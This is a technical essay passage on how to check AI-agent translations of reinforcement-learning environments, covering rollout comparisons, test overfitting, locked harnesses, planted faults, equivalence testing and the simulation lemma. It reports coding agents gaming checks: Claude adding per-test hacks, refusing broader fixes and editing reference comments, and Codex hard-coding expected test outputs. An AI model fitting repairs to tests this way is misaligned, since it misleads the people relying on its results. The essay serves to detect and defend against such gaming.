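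The sample also gives the first differing byte of video memory, at offset 0340. On a Game Boy, that part of memory holds tiles, the small pictures that make up the screen. So an earlier instruction probably stored a wrong byte when the game loaded its graphics, and the drawing code may be fine. The error could have happened hundreds of frames earlier, because a wrong tile isn't visible until the game puts it on the screen.

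A tester who can save the whole state of both programs can find when their video memory first differed. If it already differed at frame 423, the cause is earlier; otherwise it is later. As long as the difference persists once it appears, the tester can find the frame with ten such comparisons and the instruction within it with at most 15 more.

Programmers have compared internal data like this for decades. According to *Support for Debugging Automatically Parallelized Programs*, people at NASA Ames did so as early as 1985, when a program they had ported to a four-processor Cray 2 showed subtle intermittent problems. They made both versions print their arrays and inspected the results. *The Removal of Numerical Drift from Scientific Models* (2013) credits Abramson and Sosic with naming the technique "relative debugging" in 1994. Their tool, Guard, ran debuggers on several versions of a program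 at once and compared chosen data structures, within an optional tolerance. Choosing the data structures could take a lot of work, which an agent can now do.

Once the tester knows which routine first produced a different result, a resynchronised test of that routine alone helps show whether the mistake is in the routine or in whatever supplied its input.

Because the first divergence can hide later ones, progress is easy to misjudge. Suppose the port makes a damage error on turn 7 of a Pokémon battle and an unrelated weather error on turn 30. After the agent fixes the damage error, the battle still fails, now on turn 30. The number of passing battles hasn't changed, so an agent that watches only this number might undo the correct fix. The number of matching turns before the first divergence is a better guide, since it has risen from 6 to 29.

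### What component tests add

A wrong pixel or a runner that falls over could have many causes, while a failed component test points to one function. In the March version of their study, Karten and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the component tests.

For HalfCheetah, the agent had not produced a working port after 42 iterations and 35 minutes when it had only eight end-to-end tests. It could not trace the unstable motion to mistakes such as a wrong sign in the Coriolis force, and it kept rewriting code and adding patches for stability. With component and interaction tests, it finished in 5 iterations. For Pong, the agent took 15 iterations without these smaller tests and 13 with them, but the run without them took more than twice as long.

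Karten and colleagues conclude that the smaller tests are critical. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

The experiments covered two environments, apparently with one run per condition. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a difference of two iterations on Pong could easily be luck. Changing the agent made a bigger difference than changing the tests. With the same prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only 3 iterations to translate Pong.

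The ablation's figure of 5 iterations for HalfCheetah is also questionable, because it may be an average per revision rather than the total for a complete translation. Elsewhere, the same version of the study reports that this translation took 20 iterations and cost $3.26 over four revisions of the ground-contact code. The ablation reports a quarter of each, 5 iterations and $0.82. If the 5 is an average, the fair comparison is 42 iterations against 20.

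Iterations also differ in how much work they involve. The failed run's 42 iterations cost $0.17 in total, or less than half a cent each, while the successful run's 5 cost about 16 cents each. The failed run therefore cost about a fifth as much as the successful one. It also ended before the 50 iterations that the study normally allows before a human steps in.

Finally, the agent may not have had a good rollout comparison to work with. Karten and colleagues attribute its slower progress on Pong to "coarse statistical feedback", whereas a step-by-step comparison can identify, for example, one wrong pixel in frame 847. The experiment therefore compares component tests with rather vague end-to-end tests, and it doesn't show how well an agent could repair a port from detailed step-by-step reports.

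In Chedeau's Rust port of Pokémon Showdown, only 80 of 2.4 million battles still diverge, which suggests that detailed reports can help a lot with repairs. Chedeau had Claude translate most of the code before running the pieces together, then relied on side-by-side battles to guide the repairs. Progress was extremely slow at first because the agent reinvented its debugging tools whenever it lost its earlier context. Chedeau then had it write one script that printed the random draws, the actions and the chain of function calls for a single step, so that every investigation could start from the same information.

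Finding bugs from the step where the port first diverges from the original may work less well for physics. In a Pokémon battle, most bugs affect only one move or ability. A wrong sign in HalfCheetah's forces affects the whole body from the first step, so knowing when the programs diverged doesn't narrow the search much.

In PokeJAX, component tests caught 68% of the bugs, interaction tests 24% and rollout comparisons 8%. These shares depend on the order of the tests. Component tests ran first, so their share includes every bug they could catch, even those that rollout comparisons would also have exposed. Suppose there were 100 bugs and rollout comparisons alone would have revealed 90 of them. If the earlier tests had already removed 92, rollout comparisons could have caught at most the remaining 8.

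The rollout comparison was worth running, because more than 2,500 smaller tests had missed about one in twelve of the known bugs. But this 8% doesn't measure how many bugs a rollout comparison can find, and none of the three shares includes bugs that nobody found.

Koldunov and colleagues point out that routines in scientific code often depend on data stored elsewhere in the program, so testing them one at a time can be impractical. For their ocean model, they instead told the agent to translate line by line and never to simplify or improve anything. An earlier attempt had failed because of accumulated small improvements, such as replacing a lookup table with an approximate formula. Each one produced plausible output but led to a long search for the error. Under the stricter rule, any difference in behaviour from the Fortran counted as a bug in the port. A GPU port like PokeJAX can't follow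 this rule fully, because it has to reorganise the program.

The agent has to rerun all its tests after each repair, because further edits can break working code. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T2J-BENCH*, had agents convert 63 machine-learning programs from PyTorch to JAX and then gave them a second round to improve the results. With ordinary prompting, 7 programs improved and 22 got worse. With a harness that ran the original program, compared it with the port and passed the findings to the agent, 11 improved and 2 got worse. The two groups started from different first drafts, so the harness may not explain all of the difference.

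### How a repair can fit the check

An agent can make a failing episode pass by correcting the rule the port got wrong or by adding an exception that covers only that episode.

Chedeau saw Claude take such shortcuts repeatedly. If a proper fix meant changing more than one or two files, Claude tended to refuse and add whatever hack made the specific test work. It also wrote simplified versions of difficult methods, some so poor that starting again was easier than repairing them. Chedeau had used a script to copy the original JavaScript into comments beside the Rust code, so that Claude would always have the correct version in front of it, but Claude sometimes edited those comments.

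Suppose a port rounds damage wrongly in 6% of battles, and six of 100 test battles diverge from the original. The agent could correct the rounding, or it could subtract one hit point for the six combinations of Pokémon and move that failed. Either change makes all 100 battles pass. But with the six exceptions, nearly 6% of new battles still diverge, so the port has only about a 0.2% chance of passing 100 new ones.

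Researchers in automatic program repair call this problem overfitting (*Accepted but Wrong*, 2026). *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) measured it on a benchmark of real software issues. When models could see a set of generated tests while revising their code, overfitting increased, and 14 of 22 revised patches failed the hidden tests. Telling the model only whether it had passed reduced overfitting to the visible tests, but slightly fewer of its patches passed the hidden ones. A tester who hid the details of each divergence would probably face the same trade-off. It makes more sense to give the agent full details for some seeds and withhold other seeds entirely.

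*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Agents received 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. For the C compiler task, the agent Codex stored the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The automatic search that directed the agent had already produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

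Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the features worked separately but failed together. The hidden tests were also harder than the visible ones, so the difference between the two scores reflects difficulty as well as overfitting. That difference therefore can't predict how often a port would fail on new seeds of the same kind.

Nothing suggests that the five ports in the Karten study contain tables of recorded episodes, and training a policy in such a port would soon expose them. Ordinary special cases in the code are harder to rule out. The published algorithm doesn't specify whether the harness draws new seeds after a repair. Humans designed the test structure, but the printed prompts have the agent write the component and interaction tests. The agent also ran in a mode that approves its actions automatically, and Karten and colleagues don't describe any lock on the test files.

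The component test that the agent adds after each repair can give some protection. The tester should first run it on the code from before the repair. If it passes there, it could not have caught the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) notes that even a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards may cover only one form of the mistake and lead the agent to a partial fix. In the damage example, a test for only one of the six combinations would pass with just the exception for that combination in place.

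The expected answer must also come from the original program. Feng and colleagues warn that tests written only against the port can build in the port's mistakes. In their example, the original returns an object with several named fields and the port returns a bare array. A test that flattens both into lists of numbers passes, although any code that uses the named fields would fail with the port.

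Optimising for speed can also fit the port to the tests. After a port passes, Karten and colleagues ask the agent to make it as fast as possible, and each change stays only if the port still passes the same tests. They suggest changes such as using smaller data types and not drawing frames that nobody will see. An agent might take the first suggestion too far and store a turn counter as a signed 8-bit integer, which can hold numbers only up to 127. The port would still pass if every test battle ended by turn 100.

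Reusing the seeds makes this worse. If an optimisation introduces a bug that affects 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that a check of 100 episodes will miss it. If the check misses it and the seeds stay the same, the check will probably miss it after every later optimisation. With new seeds each time, ten rounds would cover 1,000 different episodes and almost certainly expose the bug.

### Fresh seeds after the last change

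If the port has been fitted to the test seeds, the tester can draw new ones after the last repair and the last optimisation. If 100 fresh episodes all match, the 2.95% upper limit on the rate of divergence applies again.

Hidden tests are unusually easy to create for a port because the original program can supply the right answers for as many new seeds as the tester likes. For an ordinary program, someone has to write each test and work out the right answer.

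A failure on the fresh seeds doesn't prove that the agent took shortcuts, because even an honest agent fixes only the bugs that earlier episodes exposed, and new episodes can still expose others. Once the agent has used the fresh seeds to repair the port, the tester has to draw another set for the next check.

Repeating this until a set passes brings back some of the original problem. Suppose a port diverges in 3% of episodes and the repairs never reduce that rate. Each fresh set of 100 episodes has a 4.8% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten sets passes is 39%. The tester should report the number of attempts. A tester who plans for up to ten sets can require 174 clean episodes in each, which keeps the total chance of accepting such a port just under 5%.

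### A harness the agent cannot edit

Fresh seeds don't help if the agent has changed the comparison. The tester should keep the harness and the reference where the agent can run them but not edit them, so that a pass at least comes from the comparison the tester intended.

Feng and colleagues let the agent run the original PyTorch program while it works, but they grade the port on a separate machine with no PyTorch and no network connection. The grading code compares the port's outputs with outputs recorded from the original in advance, and the agent never sees the recordings or the grading code. This setup also catches a port that calls the original program, which would otherwise match it perfectly. A port of an environment could cheat in the same way. For example, a Rust emulator used from Python could import the Python emulator it is supposed to replace.

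In Feng and colleagues' repair harness, the parts that diagnose and verify can only read the port, and a separate part makes the changes. This prevents the part that verifies a repair from altering the code to make it pass.

A harness that nobody has tampered with can still be wrong. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes one that passed all its own checks while it contained serious mistakes. An early version passed 15 of 15 checks with three defects, a later one passed 41 of 41 with five, and another passed 62 of 62 with one more. Reviews by people and AI systems found these defects. In a rollout comparison, similar mistakes might be forgetting to compare the rewards or accidentally comparing the reference with itself.

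### Deliberately broken ports

The best way to find such mistakes is to give the harness something it should reject. In a July guide to large code migrations, Anthropic (2026) recommends running the tests on the original program to confirm they pass, then on deliberately broken code to confirm they fail.

Programmers usually call this mutation testing. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) calls it a "falsification test" and says it is especially important when one agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the results. An agent can also do most of the work of planting the faults.

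Suppose a tester makes 20 copies of a finished Pokémon port and plants one fault in each. One copy has the wrong hit chance for a move, another rounds damage up instead of down, and so on. The tester then runs the same 100 fresh battles with every copy. Seventeen copies diverge from the reference and three pass, so the check has caught 85% of the faults. The tester now looks at the three it missed:

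- One fault changed a line whose result the program never uses. The port behaves exactly as before, so no comparison could catch it.
- One affects a move that didn't come up in any of the battles. More battles might catch it, and a component test for that move certainly could.
- One puts a wrong value in a hidden counter, but every battle ended before the counter mattered. Comparing the internal state would catch it.

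The harmless change shouldn't count, so the check caught 17 of 19 faults, or 89%. But most faults that a check misses may be real rather than harmless. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a manual review of 65 planted faults that a set of tests had missed. Of these, 49 were serious bugs in unusual cases, 9 had no effect, and 7 were unclear.

Nineteen faults are a small sample. If they are typical of the agent's mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the share the check catches is 67% to 99%.

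The tester can use this share to estimate how many real bugs remain. Suppose the check found 34 bugs while the agent was repairing the port. If the check catches 17 bugs in every 19, the port probably had about 38 to begin with, so about four are left. The confidence interval for the number left runs from zero to 17.

This estimate assumes that the planted faults are as hard to catch as the real ones. If each of the 17 broke more than half of the battles, catching them is no evidence that the check would catch a bug that affects one battle in 200. The tester should therefore record how many battles each fault broke and include some faults meant to affect few battles. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that planted faults are informative only if they resemble real bugs. A good way to get realistic faults is to undo old repairs in the port and see whether the fresh battles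 catch the bugs again. But the check has already caught those bugs once, so they are probably easier to catch than average.

The tester also has to run the broken copies rather than just ask a model whether the check would catch them. *STMutants* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, found language models unreliable at this kind of analysis when a fault takes effect only after a delay or depends on the program's state. Those are also the faults a rollout comparison is most likely to miss.

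When Feng and colleagues planted bugs in their reference solutions for one group of tasks, 84% of the checks failed at least once. Most of the checks can therefore fail, but the percentage doesn't measure what share of the bugs they caught, because one obvious bug can set off many checks.

After finding the two real gaps, the tester in the Pokémon example would add tests for them, and the check would then catch all 19 faults. But 100% would be the wrong figure to report, because the tester wrote the new tests knowing those faults. Similarly, the team behind the harness with nine defects planted 16 faults that imitated the old defects, and three went undetected until the team added checks aimed at them. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* therefore treats the final perfect score as evidence that the old defects won't return unnoticed, not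 as a measure of how well the harness detects new ones. To measure that, the tester has to plant new faults, just as a repaired port has to be checked on new seeds.

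## Testing whether trained policies carry over

Even after many repairs, a port can diverge from the reference in rare battles or in the last digits of a position. Someone who only wants to train policies may not care, as long as a policy trained in the port also works in the reference. A policy transfer test, the last of the four levels in the Karten study, measures directly whether it does.

### Training in one program and scoring in both

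The tester first trains several policies in the port, each from a different seed, because training is random. The tester then freezes the policies, lets each one play many episodes in both programs, and compares the average scores. Finally, the tester trains a second group of policies in the reference and scores them in both programs in the same way.

Testing port-trained policies in the reference exposes different mistakes from testing reference-trained policies in the port. Suppose a port of a racing game mistakenly gives points whenever a car scrapes a certain wall. Policies trained in the port will learn to scrape it, and might score 1,000 there but only 200 in the reference. Policies trained in the reference get no points for scraping the wall, so they don't learn to do it, and they score the same in both programs.

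Suppose instead that the port leaves out a shortcut. Policies trained in the reference rely on it and do worse in the port. Policies trained in the port never learn to use it, so they score the same in both programs. But they are slower in the reference than they could have been, and the tester can see this only by comparing both groups of policies there.

*UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots, includes a test in which policies trained in each of two physics simulators are run in the other. Each policy keeps the reward settings it was trained with, so a change in score comes from the physics. Someone testing a port may prefer to use each program's own rewards, because the agent translated the reward code too.

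Trained policies reach states that random or scripted actions seldom do, but which states they reach depends on how well they perform. The HalfCheetah policies in the Karten study average between about 1,000 and 1,400 points over 1,000 steps. The reward is mostly forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort, so the best average corresponds to a speed between 1.4 and 2 metres per second. Strong HalfCheetah policies score over 10,000, which requires running at more than 10 metres per second. The transfer test therefore gives little evidence about how the port handles a foot hitting the ground at those higher speeds.

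Karten and colleagues suggest repeating the test as training improves, because stronger policies reach states that weak ones never visit and could reveal gaps that the present test misses.

### Errors that don't change the average

A score is a total over an episode, averaged over many episodes, so even quite large errors can leave it unchanged. If a bug changes the winner in 10% of card games, half of them in each direction, the win rate does not change. Two-player games are especially prone to this. If an attack hits 80% of the time instead of 85% and both players use it, both are worse off, and the error may hardly affect who wins.

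A policy can also adapt to an error or avoid it. If a move does too little damage in the port, policies trained there may choose other moves, and their scores in the two programs will match.

Measuring more than the score helps. *UniLab* also reports how often the robot succeeds and how far its joints are from their target positions. For a card game, the tester could compare the length of games and how often each card is played. Two programs with the same win rate but different game lengths probably implement different rules.

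### Why "no significant difference" is the wrong standard

The two average scores nearly always differ a little, so the tester needs a rule to decide whether the gap matters. Karten and colleagues' published algorithm trains a policy in the port, scores it in the reference, and repairs the port until the gap "is not statistically significant".

A gap is statistically significant if a gap that large would rarely occur by chance when the true averages are equal. "Rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time. A gap that isn't significant may be small, or it may be large but measured too imprecisely to rule out chance.

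Suppose a tester runs ten policies in each program, and scores have a standard deviation of about 500 points between policies. If the tester treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 500 × √(2/10), or about 224 points, so the difference has to exceed about 470 points to be significant. With an average score of 1,400, a port that lowered the policies' scores by a third could pass.

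A less careful tester would pass even more easily. With three policies instead of ten, a gap of 1,100 points wouldn't be significant.

Drug regulators faced the same problem with generic medicines, where a manufacturer must show that a new product reaches the blood in the same amounts as the original. The standard method was to test for a significant difference and, if none was found, check that the study would probably have detected a gap large enough to matter. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this method can favor less precise data. In one of Schuirmann's examples, products count as equivalent if their true averages are within 20 units of each other. Under the old method, a study that finds a gap of 10 passes if its standard error is 6 but fails if its standard error is 2, because the gap is then significant.

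Forty years later, people still make the basic mistake. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls it one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann recommended a procedure now usually called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". It reverses the burden of proof, so the tester assumes that the programs differ by too much and looks for evidence that they don't.

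The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest gap that would matter. The true gap could be too large in two ways, so there are two assumptions to reject:

1. The true gap is Δ or more.
2. The true gap is −Δ or less.

Let d be the measured gap and SE its standard error. The tester rejects the first assumption if d is far enough below Δ, and the second if d is far enough above −Δ. "Far enough" means at least t standard errors, where t is about 1.7 or 1.8 for samples of this size and leaves a 5% chance of error in each test. The port passes only if the tester can reject both, which comes to

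|d| + t·SE ≤ Δ.

Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, which runs from d − t·SE to d + t·SE, has to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. (It is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests uses up 5%.)

TOST gives the sensible answer in Schuirmann's example. With a standard error of 6, the left side of the inequality is 10 + 1.81 × 6 = 20.9, which is over 20, so the study fails. With a standard error of 2, it is 13.6, and the study passes. Careless testing doesn't help a study pass, because noisy data widen the interval and make a pass less likely.

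Failing TOST means that the data can't rule out a gap as large as the margin, not that the programs differ. A larger test might rule one out.

Statistical methods can't determine the margin. Schuirmann leaves it to experts in medicine, "not … the statistician!", and Tomek and colleagues want researchers to state and justify it prominently. A reasonable margin for a port depends on how people will use the port. A gap of 100 points in 1,400 might be harmless to someone who just wants a working runner, but not to someone comparing two training methods whose results differ by 50 points. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that the port passes.

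Someone who trains only in the port might just care whether a policy does worse in the reference than expected, not whether it does better. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, explains how to drop one of the two tests in such cases. But if the aim is to find mistakes in the port, an unexpectedly high score is as suspicious as an unexpectedly low one.

### Recalculating the HalfCheetah result

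Although the published algorithm uses statistical significance, Karten and colleagues used TOST for their reported results, with ten seeds for each environment. For HalfCheetah the margin is 100 points. The averages are:

| Where the policies trained | Average scores in the two programs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| In the JAX port | 1,026 and 1,133 | 107 |
| In the original | 1,398 and 1,389 | 9 |

For the policies trained in the port, the gap is larger than the margin. TOST can't pass, whatever the spread of the scores, because the middle of the confidence interval is outside the permitted range. One of the two tests would have a p-value above 0.5, and it needs to be below 0.05.

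Yet the study counts HalfCheetah as having passed the transfer test, which is inconsistent with the printed averages and margin. One of those figures may be a misprint, or the team may have run the test on something other than the printed averages.

The gap of 107 points doesn't show that the port is bad either. If these scores also vary by about 500 points between policies, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The algorithm's rule of "not statistically significant" would then accept the same data that TOST rejects.

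In the other direction, the gap is only 9 points, but the scores have a standard deviation of about 500 points. Treating the two sets of ten scores as unrelated gives a 90% interval for the gap of about −380 to 400. This is nearly four times as wide as the margin allows, so the test would have failed even if the two averages had been identical. With the same averages and spread, the tester would need over 160 policies to bring the interval inside the margin.

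A paired analysis could give a very different result, because the same ten policies play in both programs. Suppose three policies score 900, 1,400 and 1,900 in one program and 890, 1,410 and 1,885 in the other. Scores differ by about 500 points from one policy to the next, but the differences between programs are only 10, −10 and 15. Analysing these differences removes the variation that comes from some policies being better than others.

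For the ten HalfCheetah policies trained in the original, the paired test passes if the differences between each policy's scores in the two programs have a standard deviation below about 157 points. This requires a correlation of about 0.95 between the policies' scores in the two programs. That is quite possible if the port is good, and the ten pairs of scores would show whether the differences are small enough.

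However, pairing can't narrow the gap of 107 for the policies trained in the port, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

The table also allows a comparison between policies trained in the port and policies trained in the original, as in the racing example. Tested in the same program, those trained in the port score about 260 to 370 points lower, depending on which of the two averages belongs to which program. This gap is much larger than either of those the transfer test measures, and it arguably matters most to someone planning to train in the port.

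The difference could still be luck. The two groups contain ten different policies each, so their scores can't be paired. With a spread of 500 points in each group, the uncertainty is again about ±390 points. The two groups may also have trained with different software. But the data don't show that training in the port works as well as training in the original, since they are compatible with a loss of 600 points or more.

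### The card game and the other exact ports

The card game policies trained in the Python original did 3.2 percentage points better in the port (57.5% against 54.3%). How much this means depends on the number of games. If the games are independent and use different random draws in the two programs, the calculation gives:

| Games in each program | 90% interval for the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
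| 100 | −8.3 to 14.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.5 to 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 to 4.4 |

With a margin of five points, for example, the port would fail with 100 or 1,000 games and pass with 10,000. But with 10,000 games the interval doesn't include zero, so the two programs would differ, though by less than the margin. Tomek and colleagues describe this combination for medical data, where it usually means that an effect is real but too small to matter. For a port that is supposed to match the original exactly, it would mean that something is wrong.

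Any difference in scores is odd for a port that matched the original exactly over 100 episodes. In the published results, the Pokémon scores are identical in the two programs, but the scores for the other three exact ports (the card game, Pong and the Game Boy) differ slightly.

The gap of 3.2 points most likely arose because the harness didn't match the random draws for scoring. With 1,000 games in each program, a gap of that size would then be unremarkable.

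Scores could also differ for other reasons. A policy often picks its actions at random, favouring some over others, so the harness has to match those draws too. The neural network may also run in different software for each program, and a rounding difference could occasionally change which action it picks. Or the port could have a bug that the 100 scripted episodes never reached. Matched draws and actions would explain Pokémon's identical scores, but a policy that won every battle would score the same in both programs even if the draws and actions differed.

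A tester can distinguish chance differences from bugs by scoring the policy twice in the original, with different seeds. If those two scores differ by about three points, a three-point gap between the original and the port isn't evidence of a bug.

An even better test gives both programs the same random draws and the same actions from the trained policy. The transfer test then becomes a rollout comparison with a good player, and any difference between their results means the programs have diverged.

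Matching also reduces the number of games needed. If a share p of games diverge, the win rates can differ by at most p, because every other game has the same winner in both programs. After a hundred fresh games without a divergence, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below 2.95%, and therefore that this policy's win rates differ by less than three points. Without matched draws, showing the same with TOST would take about 1,500 games in each program, even if the two win rates came out equal. The matched test would also show the step where the programs first diverged, which a gap in win rates would not.

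### How much a small error can cost

Transfer tests cover only the policies that somebody trained, but the simulation lemma covers every policy. It at first seems to justify accepting a port with small errors. Kearns and Singh proved it in 2002 for programs that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The learned model corresponds to the port.

The lemma concerns the *value* of a policy, which is its expected total reward with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Karten and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so if no reward is more than 1, the largest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

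Kearns and Singh require that, for every state and action, the model's rewards and the probability of each possible next state are within α of the real ones. If α is small enough, every policy has nearly the same value in both. But "small enough" is severe: to keep the values within ε, α must be of the order of

(ε / (N·T·G))²,

where N is the number of states, T the number of steps that matter and G the largest total reward over those steps. With 1,000 states, 100 steps, a maximum total of 100 and ε = 1, this is about 10⁻¹⁴.

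Later versions add up the errors over all next states, so they don't need N. Let δ be half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If an attack hits 80% of the time instead of 85%, the probabilities of a hit and a miss are each off by 0.05, so δ is 0.05. If a tester pairs the two programs' random draws so that the programs agree as often as possible, δ is also the chance that they go to different states in one step.

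Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern version. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are off by at most r, and transitions are off by at most δ, then the two values differ by at most

r/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)².

The square in the second term makes transition errors much more harmful than reward errors. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 1 point out of 100, while a transition error of the same size could, by this formula, cause a loss of up to 99.

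Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic, because it lets the programs part company over and over again. They can do so only once. After t steps, the chance that they are still together is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. While they are together, they earn the same apart from the reward error. In the worst case, once they part, one program pays the full reward at every step and the other pays nothing. Adding up the losses gives a limit of

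1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

With exact rewards and γ = 0.99, the two limits compare as follows:

| Transition error δ | Older limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The older limit of 495 is uninformative, since no policy can lose more than 100. Lobel and Parr's limit can't be tightened, because they describe a case that reaches it. In that case, a policy earns one point at every step forever in the reference, but each step in the port has a chance δ of leading to a dead end where the policy earns no more points. With δ = 0.001, the policy is worth 100 in the reference and 91 in the port.

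Lobel and Parr also show that the possible loss from training in the port is twice as large. With δ = 0.001, the policy that is best in the reference may score 9 points too low in the port, and a worse one may score 9 points too high. The policy that scores best in the port can therefore be up to 18 points worse than the best policy when both are run in the reference.

Most errors lower the score far less than these limits, which assume the worst possible consequence every time. The attack with the wrong hit chance, for instance, wouldn't make a player lose 83% of the score.

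### Why agreement within a tolerance doesn't satisfy the lemma

The lemma's error limits must hold in every state, but a rollout comparison visits only some states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version that needs only the average error over the states one policy visits, but adds a term for how much the policy being evaluated differs from that policy. A comparison with scripted actions would therefore provide little evidence about a trained policy that behaves quite differently.

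A more basic problem for HalfCheetah is that the error in the lemma is a difference between two sets of probabilities. Karten and colleagues require the outputs to agree within 10⁻³, but this is a distance between two positions, so it can't be used as that error.

Suppose that after a certain action the runner's position is 1.000 metres in the reference and 1.001 in the port. HalfCheetah has no randomness after the start of an episode, so each program moves to its own position with probability 1 and to the other's with probability 0. The differences in probability add up to 2, so δ is 1, its maximum. The lemma then allows a loss of 99 points out of 100. It would allow the same loss if the positions differed only in the last digit, because it doesn't depend on how close the two states are.

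Lobel and Parr mention other results that do take distance into account, for programs whose transitions are smooth, meaning that nearby states lead to nearby next states. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.001 and multiplies the existing error by at most K. If K is 1, errors add up without growing, so the positions are at most 0.001 × t apart after t steps. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the total loss is at most 9.9 points. This also assumes that the policy's reaction to the difference in position does not multiply the existing error by more than K.

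If errors grow by 10% a step (K = 1.1), they grow faster than γ = 0.99 shrinks the later rewards, so the calculation gives no upper limit over an endless run. Contact with the ground makes the problem worse.

An exact form of the simulation lemma shows what the tester would really need to know. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning, Jamieson states it for two programs with the same rewards:

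Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V.

Here Q and Q̂ are the values of taking a given action and then following the policy, in the reference and in the port. P and P̂ are the transition probabilities of the two programs, and V is the value of each state in the reference. The last part, (P − P̂)V, is the difference in value between the reference's next state and the port's. The rest adds up these differences along the port's path, giving less weight to later ones.

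So an error in the next state affects the score only if it changes how well the policy can do from there. In the example, the effect at each step is the difference in value between standing at 1.000 metres and at 1.001. If this is never more than 0.0001, the total loss is at most about 0.01 points. But if the runner lands on its back instead of its feet because of a millimetre, the error at one step could remove a large part of the score. Errors can also cancel in the equation, since some raise the value of the next state and others lower it.

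Nobody knows V exactly, but PPO, the training method Karten and colleagues used, normally trains a second network to estimate it. In a resynchronised comparison, a tester could give both next states to that network at each step and, out of many thousands of tiny disagreements, first investigate those where the estimates differ most. The estimates are unreliable in states that the policy has rarely visited, so a small difference there wouldn't prove much.

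## What agreement with the reference leaves unexamined

Rollout comparisons and transfer tests measure how closely a port follows its reference. They don't show whether the reference is right or how the port behaves on untested inputs. Several ports have had problems that these checks don't cover, and where a port differed from its reference, the port was sometimes better.

### Errors in the reference

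The card game port in the Karten study has to match a Python program that the team built from rules on official websites. But people who train on the port presumably want policies that can play Pokémon TCG Pocket, a commercial mobile game. If the Python program implements a rule incorrectly, a faithful port repeats the error and every comparison passes.

In the real game, for example, knocking out one of the strong cards marked "ex" earns two points. Suppose the Python program awards only one. The port then also awards one, component tests based on the Python program's output check for one, 100 episodes match exactly, and policies score the same in both programs. The port passes at all four levels, but policies trained in it don't learn how valuable those cards are as targets.

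Karten and colleagues report that an early attempt used the rules of a different trading card game, and that component tests and a check against the rules caught the errors. The mistake was probably in the JAX code, because they count this attempt in the cost of the translation. If so, a comparison with the Python program could also have exposed it. If the mistake had been in the Python program, only a check against the real game's rules would have caught it.

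A tester could also record games in the real app, feed the same draws, coin flips and choices into the Python program, and check that each turn ends the same way. The opponent's hidden cards would make this awkward, but even a few dozen games would cover the common rules.

PokeJAX has a similar problem, because Pokémon Showdown is itself a reimplementation of the cartridge games. According to pkmn's testing notes, Showdown uses the random-number generator of the fifth and sixth generations for every generation, and draws from it in a different order from the cartridges. Players also find ordinary rule errors. In the *RBY & Tradebacks Bug Report Thread*, a forum thread about first-generation battles, one player reports that Showdown kept restoring the used-up use of Metronome, a move that performs another move at random, so the player never ran out. Another post in the thread reports that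 Counter, which returns damage to the attacker, fails when its user is behind a decoy, although it works on the cartridge. Both reports are about first-generation rules, so they don't show that PokeJAX has either bug.

Whether a port should copy such bugs depends on which game the policies trained in it will play. A policy for Showdown's online battles should learn Showdown's rules, including the mistakes, but a policy for the cartridge game should not learn those mistakes. The pkmn engine therefore has a separate mode for each. When the engine and Showdown disagree about a rule, the engine's developers consult code recovered from the cartridges. They also warn that the two programs can agree and both be wrong.

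The reference can also change after the test. The player who described the Metronome bug had already submitted a fix. Once Showdown includes the fix, a port that copied the bug will no longer match. A tester should therefore record which version of the reference the port matched.

### HalfCheetah's several references

For HalfCheetah, "the reference" was not always the same program:

| Part of the study | Program used alongside the port |
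|---|---|
| Translation | MuJoCo's source code, with MJX named as the target |
| Rollout comparison | not named, probably Gymnasium's MuJoCo version |
| Policy transfer test | MJX |
| Speed measurements | Gymnasium, MJX and Brax (another physics engine in JAX) |

The second row is an inference. Karten and colleagues list MuJoCo as the source of the translation and blame four failed tests on the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. MJX uses 32-bit numbers, as the port does, so at least those four tests probably compared the port with MuJoCo.

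The third row matters more. The policies that scored 1,398 and 1,389 points were trained in MJX. The transfer test ran every policy in the port and in MJX, so it gives no direct evidence about Gymnasium's version, which most published HalfCheetah results use. MJX is itself a port of MuJoCo. Even if the port's scores were within 100 points of MJX's, and MJX's within 100 of MuJoCo's, the port and MuJoCo could still differ by nearly 200 points.

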